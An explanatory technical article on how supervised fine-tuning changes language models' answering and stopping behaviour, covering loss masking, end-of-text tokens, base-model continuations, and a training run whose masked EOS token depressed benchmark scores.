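# What supervised fine-tuning changes in a pretrained language model: answer length, stopping, repetition and self-generated questions

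## Pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and the token that ends a text

A language model is a neural network that takes text as input and assigns a probability to every possible next *token*. A token is a word, part of a word, or one of a few special symbols that don't represent text. Developers first train the network on an enormous body of general text. This stage is called *pretraining*, and it produces a *base model*. *Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) then continues the training on a much smaller set of example responses, usually together with their prompts. Most assistants go through further stages, such as *preference tuning*, which trains the model on judgements of which response is better.

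A base model given a question may answer it, but it may also repeat the question, write five more questions, or give an answer that runs on into something else. An *instruction-tuned model*, meaning a model after SFT on instructions and responses, mostly answers and stops. This change can take very little training. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a base model of 65 billion parameters on exactly 1,000 examples, about 750,000 tokens in all. Human raters found its responses equal or preferable to those of GPT-4, then the leading model, in 43% of comparisons. Pretraining uses trillions of tokens. The company Reflection used 23.8 trillion for its Beam model, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the SFT that followed as a short phase to establish response formats and tool-call syntax before reinforcement learning.

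### Two losses, one formula

The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken given the tokens before it. This is an identity of probability theory and holds for any sequence, so a network that predicts one token at a time can in principle represent any distribution over texts. Pretraining adjusts the network's parameters, written θ, to make the actual next token probable at every position. For training sequences numbered *n*, with tokens *x₁*, *x₂* and so on, the loss to minimise is

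$$L_{\text{pre}}(\theta) = -\sum_{n}\sum_{t} \log p_\theta\big(x^{(n)}_t \mid x^{(n)}_{<t}\big)$$

A token with probability 1 under the model adds nothing to this sum, one with probability 0.5 adds 0.69, and one with probability 0.01 adds 4.6. Baptista, Stuart and Tran (2026) show in *Large Language Models* that minimising the expected loss is the same as minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of mismatch) between the distribution of the training text and the model's own. A perfect base model would therefore reproduce the frequencies of its training text. If a quarter of the questions in that text come just before another question, the perfect model gives another question a probability of one quarter, because the loss does not favour answers over other continuations.

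For SFT the data come in pairs, a prompt *xᵢ* and a response *yᵢ*. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, writes the loss as the negative log-probability of each response given its prompt. Split the response into tokens by the same identity as before and this becomes

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{i}\sum_{t} \log p_\theta\big(y_{i,t} \mid x_i,\, y_{i,<t}\big)$$

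The two formulas are nearly the same. The network is the same, the logarithm is the same, and SFT starts from the parameters that pretraining left. The data have changed, and the sum now skips the prompt. A *loss mask* does the skipping. Run prompt and response together into one sequence *z* and give each token a number *m* that is 1 if the token counts towards the loss and 0 if it does not:

$$L(\theta) = -\,\frac{\sum_t m_t \log p_\theta(z_t \mid z_{<t})}{\sum_t m_t}$$

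This is the pretraining loss, averaged instead of summed, when every *m* is 1, and the SFT loss when *m* is 0 on the prompt. As *CODEBLOCK* (2026) makes explicit, the masked tokens stay in the context, so the prompt still affects every prediction of the response, but the model isn't trained to write prompts. Some accounts don't include this difference. Baptista and colleagues, for example, write that fine-tuning often minimises the pretraining loss on a different, smaller dataset.

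The loss can also give prompt tokens partial weight instead of masking them completely. Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, gave prompt tokens one weight and response tokens another, each between 0 and 1, so that (0, 1) is conventional SFT and (1, 1) is the pretraining objective. They trained 525 models, using 35 settings of the weights on five base models and three datasets. By average score on five benchmarks, the conventional setting was best in none of the 15 combinations of model and dataset, and the pretraining setting was best in one. The best setting beat the conventional one by about 6.5% on average. Some of that gain must be luck, since they picked the best of 35 settings using the same benchmarks that measured the gain. But the experiment treats pretraining and SFT as two settings of the same continuous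 weights, and settings between them also produce workable models.

### How a text ends

A language model only computes a probability for each possible next token, so it cannot stop generation itself. Separate software picks a token, appends it, and runs the network again. Forgather's *EOS Tokens and generate() Stopping Criteria*, a guide to the generation function in Hugging Face's Transformers library, describes what that software checks after each new token. Generation ends if the newest token is on a list of stop tokens, if the text so far contains a chosen *stop string*, or if the output reaches a length limit or an optional time limit. The software checks for stop tokens by comparing ID numbers. If the list is empty or holds the wrong number, the software will continue to the length limit even if the model produces its ending token.

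The oldest such token is the *end-of-text token*, or EOS, which separates documents in pretraining. Beam's recipe is typical. The pipeline joins documents end to end, puts one EOS after each, and cuts the result into sequences of 16,000 tokens. It adds no EOS where it cuts a document in the middle, so the token marks only true endings. The pipeline also blocks attention between documents and masks the first token of each new document out of the loss. Beam therefore learns to predict where a document ends but isn't trained to predict how an unrelated one begins. If developers leave that first token in the loss, the model learns both, and software that keeps generating past EOS will probably get a new document on another subject.

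In SFT, the response ends with EOS or a similar token, which needs a mask value of 1 like the other response tokens. *Supervised Fine-tuning for Geometry-aware Instruction-following* (2025) explicitly counts the tokens that end the assistant's turn among those the model must predict. The wikiHow articles in the LIMA data average 1,811 tokens, and only one loss term per article, the last, teaches the model to stop.

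*Semantics of the Unwritten* (2020) tested *Chinese-GPT2*, a base model pretrained without special tokens. Without fine-tuning, its outputs always ran to the length limit. After fine-tuning on texts that ended in EOS, 76.41% of its outputs ended with the token, and the share rose to 93.07% when the fine-tuning texts also marked the end of every paragraph. A model can therefore learn to use a token that was absent from its pretraining, though one example per text may not be enough for it to do so reliably.

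Chat is more complicated because a conversation has many endings. A *chat template* turns the conversation into one sequence of tokens, with fixed markers for the user's turns and the assistant's. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* explains that a chat model still only continues a sequence. The template usually ends with a marker that opens the assistant's turn. Without that marker, the model may continue the user's message instead of replying to it.

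A *turn-end token* closes each turn. Zhou and colleagues introduced a new one for LIMA that halts generation as EOS does, but avoids any meaning the model had learned for EOS in pretraining. Other formats, such as the one OpenAI (2025) published for its gpt-oss models, use one token to close a message and another to tell the software to stop. When asked for 2 + 2, the model writes a message of private reasoning and closes it, then writes a second message with the answer and ends it with the stop token. Software that stopped at the first closing token would return the reasoning without the answer. Conversely, if the software's list of stop tokens omits a turn-end token, generation can continue past the assistant's turn. The user's turn normally comes next in a chat template, and some fine-tuned models write that too.

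### Scores, odds and the choice of a token

Before it gives probabilities, the network gives every token in its vocabulary a score, or *logit*, written *z*. The *softmax* function turns scores into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Softmax computes probabilities from exponentials, which are never zero, so every token has some chance of being chosen. A base model can therefore already write anything that a tuned model writes, though the probability may be very small.

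Now divide the probability of token *k* by the probability of all the others together. This is its odds, and the denominator cancels:

$$\frac{p_k}{1-p_k} = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j\neq k} e^{z_j}}$$

Adding a number *c* to the score of token *k* alone multiplies its odds by *eᶜ*, which is about 2.72 when *c* is 1 and 7.39 when *c* is 2. The ratios between the other tokens' probabilities stay the same.

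Suppose a model has just written "The capital of Peru is Lima." and only three tokens can come next. "It" would begin another sentence about Lima, "What" would begin a new question, and EOS would end the text.

| Next token | Probability | At temperature 0.5 | With 1 added to the EOS score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It" | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.37 |
| "What" | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| EOS | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.40 |

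*Greedy decoding* always takes the most probable token, here "It". *Sampling* draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so here it stops one time in five. The *temperature* divides all scores before the softmax. Lowering it shifts probability towards the most probable token, which makes stopping rarer in this example. As the temperature approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding.

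Adding 1 to the EOS score doubles the probability of stopping, from 0.20 to 0.40. If the same chances held at the end of every sentence, a sampled text would continue for about one and a half more sentences on average, instead of four. Under greedy decoding, the model never stops without the added 1 and stops immediately with it. The switch happens when the added number passes 0.92, which is ln(0.50/0.20). A reader who saw only greedy outputs would think the model had acquired a new ability.

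Training adjusts these same scores. At each position, the slope of the loss with respect to *z*ₖ is *p*ₖ − 1 if *k* is the token that came next, and *p*ₖ otherwise. Each step therefore pushes the right token's score up and every other token's score down in proportion to its probability. EOS gets one push up, at the end of the response, and a small push down at every token before it. If the final token is masked, only the pushes down remain. Li, Yuan and Xu (2026), in *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement*, encountered this with a model that gave the right answer and kept writing.

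One can also change a token's score by hand, without training. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) tested this on a reasoning model that further training had caused to stop too soon, nearly always by opening a new user turn. Until the model closed its reasoning, the experimenters added −100 to the scores of EOS and of the tokens that begin a user turn, which cuts their odds by a factor of about 10⁴³. The model then wrote to the length limit in 97% of samples, and in the median sample it marked a final answer 180 times. The ban recovered some of the lost accuracy, but it did not make the model use the extra room to finish its reasoning and close it.

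### Four behaviours that look alike

People complain that a model "goes on too long" when they mean quite different things. Take an invented output that has most of them in it. The prompt is "What is the capital of Peru?", and the model continues:

> Lima. It is also the largest city in the country. What is the capital of Chile? Santiago. What is the capital of Chile? Santiago. What is the capital of Chile? Santiago. What is the capital of

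The length limit cuts the output off there. The output is long, but the answer is one word. Everything after "Lima." is *overrun*, text that the model produces after completing the requested answer. The sentence about the largest city is only overrun, but the first question about Chile is also a *self-generated follow-up question*, a new question or user turn that the model writes itself. In this case the model answers it too. When the model keeps repeating that question, the output has become a *repetition loop*, in which a word, phrase or passage recurs until something cuts generation off.

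The only behaviour missing here is a *long answer*. If the prompt had asked for a history of Lima, the model might have written an 800-word answer and then produced EOS immediately. Answer length is how much the model writes before it finishes, and a wordy model can still stop cleanly. The line between a long answer and overrun is clear when the prompt asks for a capital city or a sum, but it is a matter of judgement for open requests, since nobody can point to the word at which a history of Lima is complete.

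The other three behaviours can also occur separately. A loop can start before there is any complete answer to overrun ("The capital of Peru is the capital of Peru is"). A model can write one follow-up question, answer it and stop. Repetition is also not always a loop. Reflection encountered this problem when it used a vision-language model to transcribe scanned pages for Beam's pretraining data. The model fell into loops, especially on blank or unclear pages. Some of the loops never repeated exactly, such as a count that rose line after line, while a correct transcription of a table may repeat the same structure throughout. Reflection's detector therefore considered both measures of repetition and the kind of content on the page. It caught 99.3% of the severe cases and wrongly flagged 0.06% of clean pages. A count of output tokens would not have distinguished these cases, and a shorter average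 output after fine-tuning does not show which of the four behaviours has changed.

Fine-tuning changes the probabilities of stop tokens, new questions and repeated phrases, all of which the base model could already produce. This may be the whole difference between the two models, or the tuned model may also do something that the base model did not do at all. The first possibility is close to the superficial alignment hypothesis of Zhou and colleagues, under which pretraining supplies nearly all the knowledge and capability, and tuning selects the format.

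## What a base model does when asked a question

In *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (January 2022), OpenAI compared GPT-3, its base model at the time, with InstructGPT, which it had made from GPT-3 by SFT and preference tuning. One prompt was "Explain the moon landing to a 6 year old in a few sentences." InstructGPT replied with a sentence about people who went to the moon, took pictures and sent them back. GPT-3 wrote "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old," followed by three similar requests about relativity, the big bang and evolution.

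GPT-3's output consists entirely of follow-up requests, so there is no completed answer for it to overrun. The requests continue the prompt quite well. The age stays the same, the topics are all scientific, and one request even repeats the words "in a few sentences". A teacher's list of writing exercises might look like this. Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, gave much the same explanation in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), saying that GPT-3 predicts the pattern as if the prompt were "text on a random webpage".

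*Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (Wei, Bosma and colleagues, 2021) reports similar trouble with LaMDA-PT, a Google base model with 137 billion parameters. When asked to translate "The dog runs." into French, LaMDA-PT continued with "The dog runs after the cat". It scored near zero on most tasks that required it to write text when the task was given as a plain instruction. Wei and colleagues then fine-tuned it on more than 60 datasets rephrased as instructions and called the result FLAN. FLAN handled most instructions well but failed some easy ones. It could not return the second word of a sentence, and when told to answer a question in Danish, it translated the question into Danish.

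*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) lists four things base models do with a question: repeat it, write extra questions, add context about it, or answer it poorly, for instance incoherently or without much useful information. The list gives no frequencies and isn't complete. LaMDA-PT's dog and cat output doesn't fit any of the four very well, since the model extended the quoted sentence and ignored the instruction.

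### The question as part of a document

A base model receives a string of tokens with no information about who wrote it or why. In pretraining, such strings came from documents, and the best prediction of the next token depended on the kind of document. Write *d* for the kind. The probability of a continuation is then an average over kinds, weighted by how probable each kind is given the prompt:

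$$p(\text{next} \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_d p(d \mid \text{prompt})\; p(\text{next} \mid d, \text{prompt})$$

Bayes' rule gives the weights. A kind of document gets more weight if it is common and if it often contains text like the prompt:

$$p(d \mid \text{prompt}) \propto p(d)\; p(\text{prompt} \mid d)$$

Any model that accurately predicts a mixed collection of documents will produce these probabilities, however it computes them, even if it doesn't store a list of document types.

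Suppose the question "What is the capital of Peru?" appears in only three kinds of document. Exam sheets list questions and leave space for answers. In forum threads, the person who asks usually goes on to explain why they want to know. Study guides give each question with its answer. The numbers below are invented.

| Kind of document | Share of the question's occurrences | Another question next | More context next | An answer next |
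|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam sheet | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Forum thread | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Study guide | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.95 |
| All together | 1.00 | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.26 |

The chance of an answer in the bottom row is 0.50 × 0.02 + 0.30 × 0.20 + 0.20 × 0.95, or 0.26. A model that learned these frequencies perfectly would answer about a quarter of sampled prompts. It would write another question about half the time, although it could name the capital whenever the text looked like a study guide.

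The prompt can change the weight of each kind of document. Suppose the prompt includes the label "Answer:" after the question, and that this label follows the question in 5% of exam sheets, 1% of forum threads and 50% of study guides. Multiplying each weight by the matching percentage gives 0.025, 0.003 and 0.100, or 0.20, 0.02 and 0.78 when rescaled to add up to 1. Even if the chance of an answer within each kind of document stays the same, the overall chance rises to 0.75. The odds of an answer grow by a factor of about 8.6, the same effect as adding 2.1 to a single token's score.

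A few solved examples placed before the real question work in the same way. If we treat the questions in a document as independent, each example multiplies a document's weight by that document's figure in the last column of the table.

| Prompt | Exam sheet | Forum thread | Study guide | Chance of an answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Question and "Answer:" | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
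| One solved example, then the question | 0.04 | 0.23 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Two solved examples, then the question | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.94 | 0.90 |

People who work with base models use both methods. Lin and colleagues report that base models consistently respond when given a simple template with Markdown-style headings marking where the instruction and the response begin. They also built a prompting method from a few carefully styled examples. According to Wei and colleagues, the prompts for GPT-3 were deliberately written to resemble text that was likely in its pretraining data. For one reading test, the prompt looked like an exam with an answer key.

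Wei and colleagues used GPT-3's prompts to make the comparison with FLAN fair to LaMDA-PT. The scores below run from 0 to 100 and measure agreement with reference answers. For each test, FLAN's training left out every task of the same type, so the version tested on translation here had not been trained on translation.

| Task | LaMDA-PT, no examples | LaMDA-PT, with examples | FLAN, no examples |
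|---|---|---|---|
| English to French | 11.2 | 31.5 (5 examples) | 32.9 |
| French to English | 7.2 | 34.7 (5 examples) | 35.5 |
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 18.4 | 55.1 (10 examples) | 55.0 |
| Turning data into text (WebNLG) | 13.9 | 68.3 (3 examples) | 50.6 |

LaMDA-PT must already have been able to translate, because five translated sentences are too few to teach a network French. The examples made a translation the likely continuation. Fine-tuning helped about as much as the examples on three of the four tasks, and less on WebNLG. It also helped less on tasks that involved finishing an incomplete sentence or paragraph. FLAN beat LaMDA-PT on only three of seven tests of common sense and of working out what a pronoun refers to. The document explanation predicts this, since such prompts already look like ordinary text and leave little for fine-tuning to correct.

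Some of GPT-3's outputs also resemble a familiar kind of document. When given a short program and asked what one of its lists was for, GPT-3 wrote four multiple-choice options, labelled A to D, and didn't choose one. It did answer the question in about half of its attempts, as one would expect if it were sampling from a mixture of different kinds of document.

The explanation is easy to fit to outputs after the fact, because one can imagine a suitable document for almost any output. But it can be tested, because it predicts that a base model will answer a plain question without a template or examples if its pretraining data included many plain questions followed directly by answers.

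### How often base models answer

A few examples do not show how often base models fail to answer. *Becoming self-instruct* (AlShikh, Daaboul and colleagues, 2023) proposed the *Instruction Following Score*, which is the share of a model's responses, from 0 to 1, that read like an answer to the prompt instead of a continuation of it.

To build the measure, AlShikh and colleagues took the opening instruction and response from conversations in OpenAssistant, a public chat dataset. They joined each pair into one text and cut it at different points. They labelled the text after the cut answer-like if it began with the response, and continuation-like if it began with the rest of the instruction or with another instruction. They then trained a classifier to tell the two apart, and it was right on 97% of held-out texts.

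The models under test received 7,340 instructions, about half of them cut off partway. If the instruction is only "What if", a base model will probably finish the question, for example with "people had 40 legs?", while a tuned model should point out that the question is incomplete.

| Model | All instructions | Cut-off instructions | Complete instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (base, "davinci") | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.42 |
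| LLaMA-7B (base) | 0.34 | 0.19 | 0.50 |
| LLaMA-13B (base) | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| LLaMA-7B with a prompt suffix | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| LLaMA-13B with a prompt suffix | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| text-davinci-003 (tuned) | 0.62 | 0.37 | 0.88 |
| GPT-4 (tuned) | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| GPT-2 (base) | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.70 |

Apart from GPT-2, the base models score about 0.3 and the tuned models between 0.61 and 0.90. Much of this gap comes from the cut-off instructions, which are a slightly odd test because it is reasonable to respond to half a sentence by finishing it. On complete instructions, the base models produced answer-like text 42% to 50% of the time. GPT-3's list of requests about science is therefore a common kind of failure, but base models don't fail every time.

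The suffix in the table is a short label at the end of the prompt that marks where the response should begin. Adding it raised LLaMA-7B from 0.34 to 0.75 without any further training, which put it above the tuned text-davinci-003. The label "Answer:" had the same effect in the invented example, and the increase was similar in size.

GPT-2's score shows a limit of the measure. GPT-2 is much older and weaker than the other base models, and it is hard to believe that it follows instructions better than text-davinci-003. The classifier takes only the response as input and ignores its quality, as AlShikh and colleagues intended, so a paragraph of confident statements on the wrong subject could pass as an answer. The score is more useful for comparing versions of one model, where this kind of error probably changes less, than for ranking different models.

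AlShikh and colleagues also tracked the score during SFT. They trained LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-13B on about 410,000 examples from GPT4All, a dataset of responses written by a chat model. Both models' scores levelled off between 0.90 and 0.95 after about 8,000 examples, or 2% of the data. The training prompts included the suffix, and the untuned models already scored 0.75 and 0.81 with it. If the tests during training used it too, fine-tuning raised the scores by only 0.10 to 0.20.

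The content of the answers kept changing for longer. A second test had 100 questions of taste, such as whether cats or dogs make the better pet, and gave credit for answers that didn't take a side. Most of the improvement on it came after the first 8,000 examples. AlShikh and colleagues call the early phase "format-infusion" and the later one "knowledge-infusion". The second name is an overstatement, since a habit of answering "it depends" isn't really knowledge. Their result shows, for two models and one dataset, that a model can learn to answer questions long before the content of its answers stops changing.

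### Answers in the pretraining data

A model can be called a "base model" whatever its pretraining text contains, and pretraining text has changed since GPT-3. *Position* (2025), a paper on how to evaluate the reasoning of base models, lists synthetic datasets among the usual pretraining sources, alongside web pages, textbooks, academic papers and code. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) treats an older OpenAI model, davinci-002, as its most important base model. It notes that outsiders can't rule out that newer base models, such as Llama and Mistral, were trained on the outputs of other language models.

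Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family is the clearest case of base models that follow instructions. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) describes them as already strong at this. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave six base models 500 questions from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics problems. They had GPT-4o-mini judge whether each response answered the question or continued the text, regardless of whether the answer was right.

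Base models of the same period can differ greatly in how they treat a plain question. The three Qwen2.5 models answered 100% of the questions without a template. DeepSeek-V3-Base, a far larger model, had the lowest answer rate of the six, and Liu and colleagues call it a nearly pure base model. The Llama and DeepSeek models answered more often when the prompt described a conversation between a user and an assistant and then opened the assistant's turn.

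Liu and colleagues also compared the accuracy of the two Qwen2.5 models specialised for mathematics under different prompts. The figures are average percentages of correct answers on five mathematics benchmarks, with greedy decoding.

| Prompt | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 33.1 | 38.2 |
| Four solved examples first | 19.7 | 23.8 |
| Qwen's own chat template | 24.2 | 26.5 |
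| User-and-assistant template | 7.9 | 0.0 |

Everything that helped older base models made these two worse. Alibaba included questions and answers from chat models in the pretraining data of Qwen2.5-Math. Liu and colleagues suspect that it joined each question *q* directly to its answer *o* and trained on the whole text. The pretraining loss for such a text splits into two parts:

$$-\log p_\theta(q, o) = -\log p_\theta(q) - \log p_\theta(o \mid q)$$

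The second part is the SFT loss, so a model pretrained on enough of these texts has in effect already had some SFT, with the plain question as its template. In the invented example, study guides have become so common that a plain question already suggests that the text is one, while an unfamiliar template or a set of examples makes the prompt look like something else.

The user-and-assistant template led to the score of 0.0 by making good solutions less likely, not by destroying the ability to do mathematics. Liu and colleagues later trained the smaller model by reinforcement learning, rewarding correct final answers, and with a suitable set of questions it reached about 40% under every template.

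These results fit the prediction that base models will answer plain questions if their pretraining text often contained questions followed by answers. They don't prove it, because Qwen2.5 differs from Llama and DeepSeek in many other ways, and Alibaba has not published the pretraining data, so it is a guess that the data joined questions to answers. A direct test would be to continue pretraining one base model on joined questions and answers, and count how many plain questions it answers before and after. Liu and colleagues gave a small Llama model this extra pretraining, but they then tracked its mathematics score under reinforcement learning, which also depends on how much mathematics the extra text contained.

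The form of the prompt also matters for recent base models outside the Qwen family. *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall* (2026) compares the base and instruction-tuned versions of Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3. The base model, given text to complete, scored 0.681 on factual recall, which was 0.116 higher than the tuned model scored through its chat interface. The base model was ahead on every type of fact. Because both the model and the prompt format differed, the gap could mean that tuning made the facts harder to retrieve or that completion is an easier test. Either way, a base model that responds badly to a question may still contain the answer.

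The results of SFT experiments therefore depend on the base model. If a Qwen2.5 model answers questions after SFT on a handful of examples, the examples may have contributed very little, because the model already answered questions before SFT. The early LLaMA models are better for testing what SFT adds, because they score about 0.3 on plain prompts. Zhou and colleagues built LIMA on one of these models, so pretraining on chat data probably doesn't explain how much their 1,000 examples achieved.

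## A 2026 training run that left the end-of-text token out of the loss

Pretraining can also determine whether a model stops after its answer. A training run at the Chinese company Baidu isolated this effect because the end-of-text token was mistakenly left out of the loss. Li and colleagues continued pretraining an existing model on another 200 billion tokens (50% general text, 30% mathematics and 20% code) and tested it on 16 benchmarks before and after. Fifteen scores rose, by between 1.3% and 45.8% of their original values, but the score on the sixteenth, BBH, fell from 47.27 to 25.14.

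BBH (BIG-Bench Hard) contains 23 types of problem, such as logic puzzles, date arithmetic and judgements about causes. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025) describes BBH as the de facto standard for testing general reasoning, though the best models had already passed 90% on it. The Baidu model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems that also take several steps, rose from 53.60 to 68.54. This suggests that its BBH result does not reflect a large loss of reasoning ability.

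For 93.67% of BBH's 6,511 problems, the scorer extracts a string from the output and requires an exact match with the correct answer. Li and colleagues therefore grouped the problems by the form of answer required. Accuracy on multiple-choice problems had fallen from 47.48% to 21.18%, which was suspicious because the model only had to name one of the listed options.

### Right answers with text after them

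On BBH, a model usually writes its reasoning and ends with a sentence such as "So the answer is Yes." A common version of the scorer takes the text after "the answer is" up to the end of the line and drops the last character, normally the full stop, which leaves "Yes". If the model keeps writing on the same line, the scorer takes the extra text too, and the match fails. Li and colleagues don't give their extraction rule, but their examples fit this one.

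In one example, the model had to decide whether a medication error had caused a man's death. It correctly concluded "So the answer is Yes." It then wrote the marker that opens a web document in Baidu's pretraining data, the address of a forum for financial analysts, and the title "Calculating expected return". The scorer received all of this as the answer.

To find out how common this was, Li and colleagues examined the 5,545 problems with a fixed set of possible answers. They counted how often the extracted text began with the correct answer, and how often the scorer then accepted it. On these problems, the score is the product of the two rates:

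$$\text{score} = P(\text{begins with the correct answer}) \times P(\text{accepted} \mid \text{begins with the correct answer})$$

Before the extra training, this was 0.5039 × 0.9982, or 50.3%. Afterwards it was 0.6925 × 0.3734, or 25.9%. The model reached the correct answer more often than before, but 62.66% of the outputs that began correctly had extra text after the answer, and the scorer rejected those, about 2,400 in all. The extra text averaged 394 characters over all the outputs that began correctly, including those that had none, or about 630 characters for each output that had any.

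Some of the failures involved more than running past a correct answer. In a date problem, the model kept repeating text about subtracting seven days and never gave an answer. In another problem, the correct answer was (A), but the model answered "(A) and (B)" and then began to describe a project with many types of files. The count includes this output as a correct beginning, although it would still be wrong without the extra text. Such cases are probably rare, because the scorer had accepted nearly every correct beginning before the extra training.

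### In the data but not in the loss

About 60% of the extra texts began with the web-document marker, so Li and colleagues checked how the training data separated documents. EOS made up 0.1% of the tokens, and a manual inspection found it in the right places, but the training code excluded it from the loss. If the run sampled the data evenly, the model's input included about 200 million EOS tokens that it was never trained to predict.

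The original model had stopped cleanly after 99.82% of its correct answers, so the run removed a behavior it already had. Li and colleagues attribute this to missing supervision. The training probably also lowered the end-of-text token's score, because masking removes the updates that raise the score and leaves those that lower it. These are strongest where a text seems about to end but continues.

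The same reasoning may explain why the model so often began a web document. In the training data, the web-document marker comes just after the end of the previous document. The outputs suggest that the marker still counted towards the loss, so the model learned to predict a new document after a finished text, but not the EOS token between them. Li and colleagues didn't measure the probabilities of these tokens, so this is a guess. Under a recipe like Beam's, which masks the first token of each new document, the model would probably have continued past the end of the text in some other way.

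### Restoring the loss on EOS

Li and colleagues then repeated the run with the same data, architecture, optimizer and settings, but this time included EOS in the loss. The BBH score rose to 66.44, above the original model's 47.27. The table gives the results for the 5,545 problems with a fixed set of answers.

| | Original model | EOS masked | EOS restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracted text begins with the correct answer | 50.39% | 69.25% | 69.31% |
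| Scorer accepts it, if so | 99.82% | 37.34% | 99.69% |
| Extra text after the correct answer | 0.18% | 62.66% | 0.31% |
| Median length of extracted text | 3 characters | 96 characters | 3 characters |
| 90th percentile of that length | 5 characters | 1,931 characters | 4 characters |

The first row differs between the two runs by only 0.06 percentage points, or about three problems, so nearly all of the repair's effect on these problems came from removing the extra text. Both runs improved on the original model by reaching the correct answer more often, but masking the EOS token hid that improvement in the unrepaired run.

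The repair also raised scores for every form of answer on BBH:

| Form of answer | Problems | Original model | EOS masked | EOS restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 4,760 | 47.48 | 21.18 | 66.28 |
| Yes or no, true or false | 751 | 69.64 | 55.79 | 87.62 |
| Number | 500 | 49.80 | 40.20 | 83.00 |
| Free text | 500 | 9.20 | 1.80 | 19.60 |

The gain on numerical answers is large, but the count of responses that began correctly covers only problems with a fixed set of answers. This makes it less certain that cleaner stopping produced the whole gain on numerical and free-text answers.

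Restoring EOS had small effects on most of the other 15 benchmarks. Eleven moved by less than one point, and five of those fell slightly. The four larger changes were all gains:

| Benchmark | What the model must write | EOS masked | EOS restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | A program | 32.32 | 42.07 |
| DROP | An answer about a paragraph | 42.74 | 46.47 |
| GSM8K | A worked solution ending in a number | 68.54 | 71.34 |
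| MBPP | A program | 45.40 | 47.40 |

All four benchmarks require the model to write out its answer, so extra text can do damage. For example, text added after a finished function may keep the code from running. Many of the other benchmarks are multiple-choice, and evaluators often score those by comparing the probabilities of the options, so the model writes no answer that could run on. MATH is one exception to the pattern, since it also requires written solutions but its score fell by 0.74. Each setting had only one training run, so some of the smaller differences are probably due to chance. Even the gain on HumanEval is only 16 of its 164 problems.

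### Stopping without fine-tuning

The models from the two runs reached the correct answer equally often but differed greatly in whether they stopped there, so a model can lose the ability to stop without getting worse at finding the answer. Document endings in the pretraining data were enough to restore stopping without SFT. If a model stops cleanly after SFT, that alone is not evidence that SFT taught it to solve anything new.

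The experiment shows that predicting EOS during continued pretraining preserves clean stopping, and that masking EOS can destroy it. It is weaker evidence that pretraining taught the model to stop in the first place, because the original model already stopped and Li and colleagues don't describe its earlier training, which may have included questions with answers.

The prompts also helped, because their solved examples would have shown the model where an answer ends. Li and colleagues don't say how many they used, but the prompts must have included some of BBH's standard examples, because the model's outputs copy phrases from them, such as "Here in this question, we are told that".

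After a series of solved examples, the natural continuation is another question rather than the end of the text. In a common setup for BBH, the software stops generation at a blank line or a capital Q, so it would remove a follow-up question before scoring. The web-document marker contains neither, so it would not stop generation. If Baidu used similar stop strings, the repaired model may sometimes have started another question instead of producing EOS, and the question would not have appeared in the output.

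The experiment therefore gives little evidence of how the repaired model would respond to a plain question in a chat, without solved examples or stop strings. It might well reply with more questions, as GPT-3 did. Baidu's result also comes from a single training pipeline, and a model trained with a different document format could keep generating text past its answer in a different way or less often.

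### When overrun looks like a loss of ability

A benchmark gives a correct answer followed by the text of a web page the same zero as a wrong answer. Engineers who saw only the BBH score might have spent weeks looking for better reasoning data. They can compute Li and colleagues' two rates from just the saved outputs and correct answers, so the rates are easy to check before changing the training data.

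Overrun had already misled evaluators in late 2023, when a public ranking of open models added DROP, which tests whether a model can count and sort facts from a paragraph. According to Hugging Face's *Open LLM Leaderboard*, most models scored below 10 out of 100, including some that did well on other tests. DROP was scored with F1, which combines the share of the output's words that appear in the correct answer with the share of the correct answer's words that appear in the output.

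In one case the correct answer was 10. The model wrote "10", left a blank line and began a new passage about a census. The prompt consisted of passages with questions and answers, so another passage was a sensible continuation. The software stopped only at the first full stop, by which time the output contained seven different words. A bug in the scorer also prevented it from recognising a number followed by a line break, so the model got zero. Without the bug, one of the seven words would have matched, giving

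$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \tfrac{1}{7} \times 1}{\tfrac{1}{7} + 1} = 0.25$$

The model would have lost three quarters of the credit purely for running on.

The same stop rule cut off answers at the decimal point, turning 12.25 into 12, and no model got a decimal answer right. Better models could score worse, because they followed the prompt's format more closely and went on to write the next passage. When Hugging Face cut the saved outputs at the first line break instead, the DROP scores agreed much better with scores on the other benchmarks. But this couldn't recover the missing decimals, and correct results would have required rerunning more than half of the examples. Hugging Face removed DROP from the ranking.

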